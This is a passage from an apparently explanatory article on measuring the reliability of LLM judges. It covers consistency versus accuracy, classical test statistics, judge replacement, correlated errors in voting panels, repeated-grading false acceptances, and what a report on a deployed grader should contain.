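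Disagreement can also limit how accurate judges can be. Suppose two judges choose between two possible verdicts on each of 100 replies, and they disagree on 30. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 30 errors between them, and one of them makes at least 15. They can't both be more than 85% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm that sounds when at least one judge must fall below a required accuracy. The alarm assumes that a correct answer exists, so it doesn't distinguish a bad judge from a standard that doesn't settle the case.

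Measuring how often a single judge disagrees with itself has the same limits. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies are acceptable. One grader always answers "acceptable", and another reads the replies but has an independent 10% chance of making a mistake on each run.

| | Always says "acceptable" | Errs on 10% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 0% | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Correct verdicts | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 on average |
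| Unacceptable replies accepted | 40 of 40 | 4 of 40 on average |
| Acceptable replies rejected | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 on average |

Anyone who chose the most consistent grader would pick the one that accepts everything. The engineer also couldn't work out the graders' accuracies from their disagreement rates. The less common verdict on any given reply could be the right one, so a disagreement rate of 18% on every reply is compatible with any error rate from 10% to 90%.

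Real judges can be both consistent and biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured the self-consistency of 16 of them across repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair was shown in both orders. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, its verdicts had an agreement of only κ = 0.289 with those answers.

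### Changes that should change the verdict

The tests of order, wording and scale check whether a verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also test edits that should reverse the verdict. They prove that a judge's score on one kind of test doesn't limit its score on the other.

In one study, LLM judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The study compared their verdicts before and after harmless edits, such as changes to the formatting or the order of the clauses, and harmful ones, such as turning a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Three people checked the edits without knowing which version was the original. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after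 only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They were worst at noticing when a claim became more confident. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% for extending a claim to a new field.

The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-offs the researchers chose. They asked for graded scores and set the cut-offs so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Less strict cut-offs would catch more of the harmful edits but also cause more false alarms.

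An engineer can run a small version of this test on the rice judge. She changes "Up to four days" to "Up to ten days" and checks that the verdict changes from pass to fail. She knows the correct verdict because she put the error in herself.

### Reliability coefficients that describe the sample

Some evaluators borrow reliability statistics from educational testing because they need no correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that three of these statistics can't measure the judge alone.

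Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu decided in advance which points each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu then had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark each point as present or absent. It returned readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

One of the statistics is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient:

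KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

Here K is the number of points on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The sum is the variance the total scores would have if the points were unrelated. KR-20 is therefore high when some answers are marked as containing most of the points and others as containing few, and the formula does not use the correct verdicts.

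Zhu calculated each statistic twice, from Haiku's verdicts and from the correct ones. These are the results with a pass mark of five points:

| Statistic | Haiku | A grader that never errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

Haiku scores higher than a perfect grader on two of the three borrowed statistics, so they don't measure the grader's accuracy. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it deserves on the whole set. Even with a perfect grader, the result still depends partly on which ten points happen to be on the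 checklist.

The near-tie on KR-20 is partly a coincidence. When Zhu placed errors randomly at Haiku's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. Haiku's real errors tended to fall in the same answers, which brought KR-20 back up. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

Zhu sorts the questions an evaluator might ask by what it takes to answer them:

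- Correct labels are necessary to find out how often the judge's decisions are right, where it errs and in which direction.
- Varied phrasings of the instructions are necessary to find out whether the verdict depends on the wording.
- Neither is necessary to find out whether the points on a checklist rank answers consistently, or whether a result would survive a different sample of points. The borrowed statistics do answer these questions.

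Measured against the labels, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its 85 errors were false acceptances. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the errors, and a developer could start by rewriting those five. If the 30 unreadable results are counted as wrong decisions, accuracy falls from 92.8% to 79.5%.

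Zhu tested only one judge. The answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so real replies would probably be harder to grade. Neither limitation affects the argument about the formulas.

### What changes when the judge changes

Correct labels also help when a developer replaces the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared eight judges on the same replies. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases from the developer MiniMax. The judges compared replies in three of the test sets and rated them on a three-level scale in one, Judge's Verdict. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

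| Test set | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar (deliberately misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge did much better on LLMBar but scored lower on two of the other sets, by margins small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one in its series and corrected for making 18 comparisons. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a clear difference, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it. The latest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the replies was reversed.

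Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. On PandaLM, the small Qwen3 judge was wrong on 22.1% of the pairs and the large one on 23.1%. If they were never wrong on the same pair, they would disagree on about 45% of the pairs, and replacing one with the other could change a chatbot's score a lot while barely changing the judge's accuracy. A developer who replaces a judge should therefore run both versions on the same stored replies and inspect the verdicts that differ.

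### Panels that share their errors

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a vote among several runs made the verdicts more accurate. The gain depends on whether the errors are independent. Let q be the judge's chance of being right on a particular reply, and p the average of q over all replies. The error correlation is

ρ = (variance of q)/(p(1 − p)).

ρ is 0 if the judge is equally reliable on every reply, and 1 if it is always right on some replies and always wrong on the rest. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of five of its verdicts is right 94.2% of the time when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.7, under the model of q that Yang and colleagues use, the vote is right only 80.7% of the time.

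In the audit, ρ on LLMBar was 0.66–0.71 for repeated runs of the MiniMax judges and 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. A steady judge usually has a high ρ, because the disagreement rate between two runs is 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p). If the runs rarely disagree, a vote can correct few errors.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The example is weak because the judge is right less than half the time, so voting among independent runs would have made it slightly less accurate. Their stronger evidence is that predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panels' accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for ρ missed by 0.8.

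Mixing different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, as Yang and colleagues' mixed panels also showed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges on a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it could have been wrong as much as 15% of the time.

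Different models still seem better than copies of one model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Even so, ten judges were worth only about 3.5 independent ones.

### When any one pass is enough

Even if a judge usually rejects an unacceptable reply, a developer who requires only one pass becomes more likely to accept that reply each time the judge grades it again. If the reply passes on 14% of runs, the chance that it passes at least once in n independent gradings is 1 − 0.86ⁿ.

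| Gradings | Accepted if one pass is enough | Accepted if most runs must pass it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 5% |
| 5 | 53% | 2% |
| 11 | 81% | 0.2% |

The same five runs accept the bad reply 53% of the time under the lenient rule and 2% of the time under the other. A developer who resubmits rejected replies until they pass is applying the lenient rule, even if unintentionally. The same happens when several teams grade the same reply and a database marks it as passed if any team passed it. Regrading every rejected reply once raises the chance of a false acceptance from 14% to 26%.

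This calculation treats gradings as independent, with a fixed error rate, as *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also does. It holds for a reply whose chance of passing is 14%. If 14% is instead the average over many unacceptable replies, some may always pass and others never, so the share that pass at least once in five gradings is between 14% and 53%.

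The engineer should decide how many gradings to run and how many passes to require before she sees any result. She can stop early if the remaining runs can't change the decision, but not because she likes the verdict so far. If she later finds a reason to regrade, such as a fault in the prompt, she should regrade the passes as well as the failures.

False acceptances also build up when a program requests new replies until one passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make the passing reply any more trustworthy. With the grader that errs on 10% of its runs and a chatbot that answers a question acceptably 60% of the time, about 7% of the replies that pass will be unacceptable. If the chatbot answers a harder question acceptably only 5% of the time, 68% of passing replies will be unacceptable, and the program will need about seven attempts on average to get a pass.

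Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks where a set of tests decided whether to accept a program. Once they included a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if they ignored the compute each attempt used. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), 69 programs by one model passed the public tests, but 25 of them failed the final tests. For another model, 11 of 62 did. The public tests never rejected a program that passed the final ones.

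### What to report about a deployed grader

The error rates should describe the whole procedure, including any vote or abstention, because the whole procedure determines what happens to each reply. To measure them, the engineer needs a random sample of replies and people who label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If she checks only the rejections that users complain about, she will never find a false acceptance.

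The sample also has to be large enough, because a judge that accepts none of 40 unacceptable replies could still have a false acceptance rate of about 7%. The labels should also be hard to guess from surface features such as length. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only such features could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets. If the engineer runs one of these programs on her own labels, its accuracy is a baseline that the judge has to beat.

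False acceptances and false rejections need separate figures, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the accepted replies are bad. The grader that errs on 10% of its runs is 90% accurate on any mix of good and bad replies, but if only 10% of the replies are good, half of those it accepts are bad.

Norman and colleagues recommend leading with κ, because judges that agreed with people on 79–85% of MT-Bench comparisons had κ values of only 0.38–0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, since at the rate of one third that they assume, 83% agreement would give a κ of about 0.75. The rest probably arises because they exclude comparisons that people called ties when calculating agreement but include them when calculating κ. A report should therefore state how it counts ties.

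It should also state what the program does with an answer it can't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated each comparison, and the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points after the debate, but the researchers hadn't logged the unreadable answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise was real.

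The entries below show a report on an invented judge of food-safety replies. People labelled 200 replies, 120 as acceptable and 80 as unacceptable. The judge graded each reply ten times and returned a verdict only if at least eight runs agreed.

| What to report | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| False acceptances | 8 of 80 unacceptable replies (10%; 95% interval 5–19%) |
| False rejections | 6 of 120 acceptable replies (5%; 95% interval 2–11%) |
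| Flip rate by item | 0% on 165 replies, 10–20% on 22, above 20% on 13; a linked file lists every reply |
| Negation-pair failures | "Yes" to both questions on 3 replies and "no" to both on 14; the standard has no middle verdict |
| Abstentions | 13 of 200 replies, of which 9 were unacceptable and 4 acceptable; all went to a person |
| Judge version | Exact model version, prompt, settings, version of the written standard, decision rule and date of the test |

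Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. The engineer should therefore keep the 200 labelled replies private and rerun them both on a schedule and whenever she changes anything in the last row.
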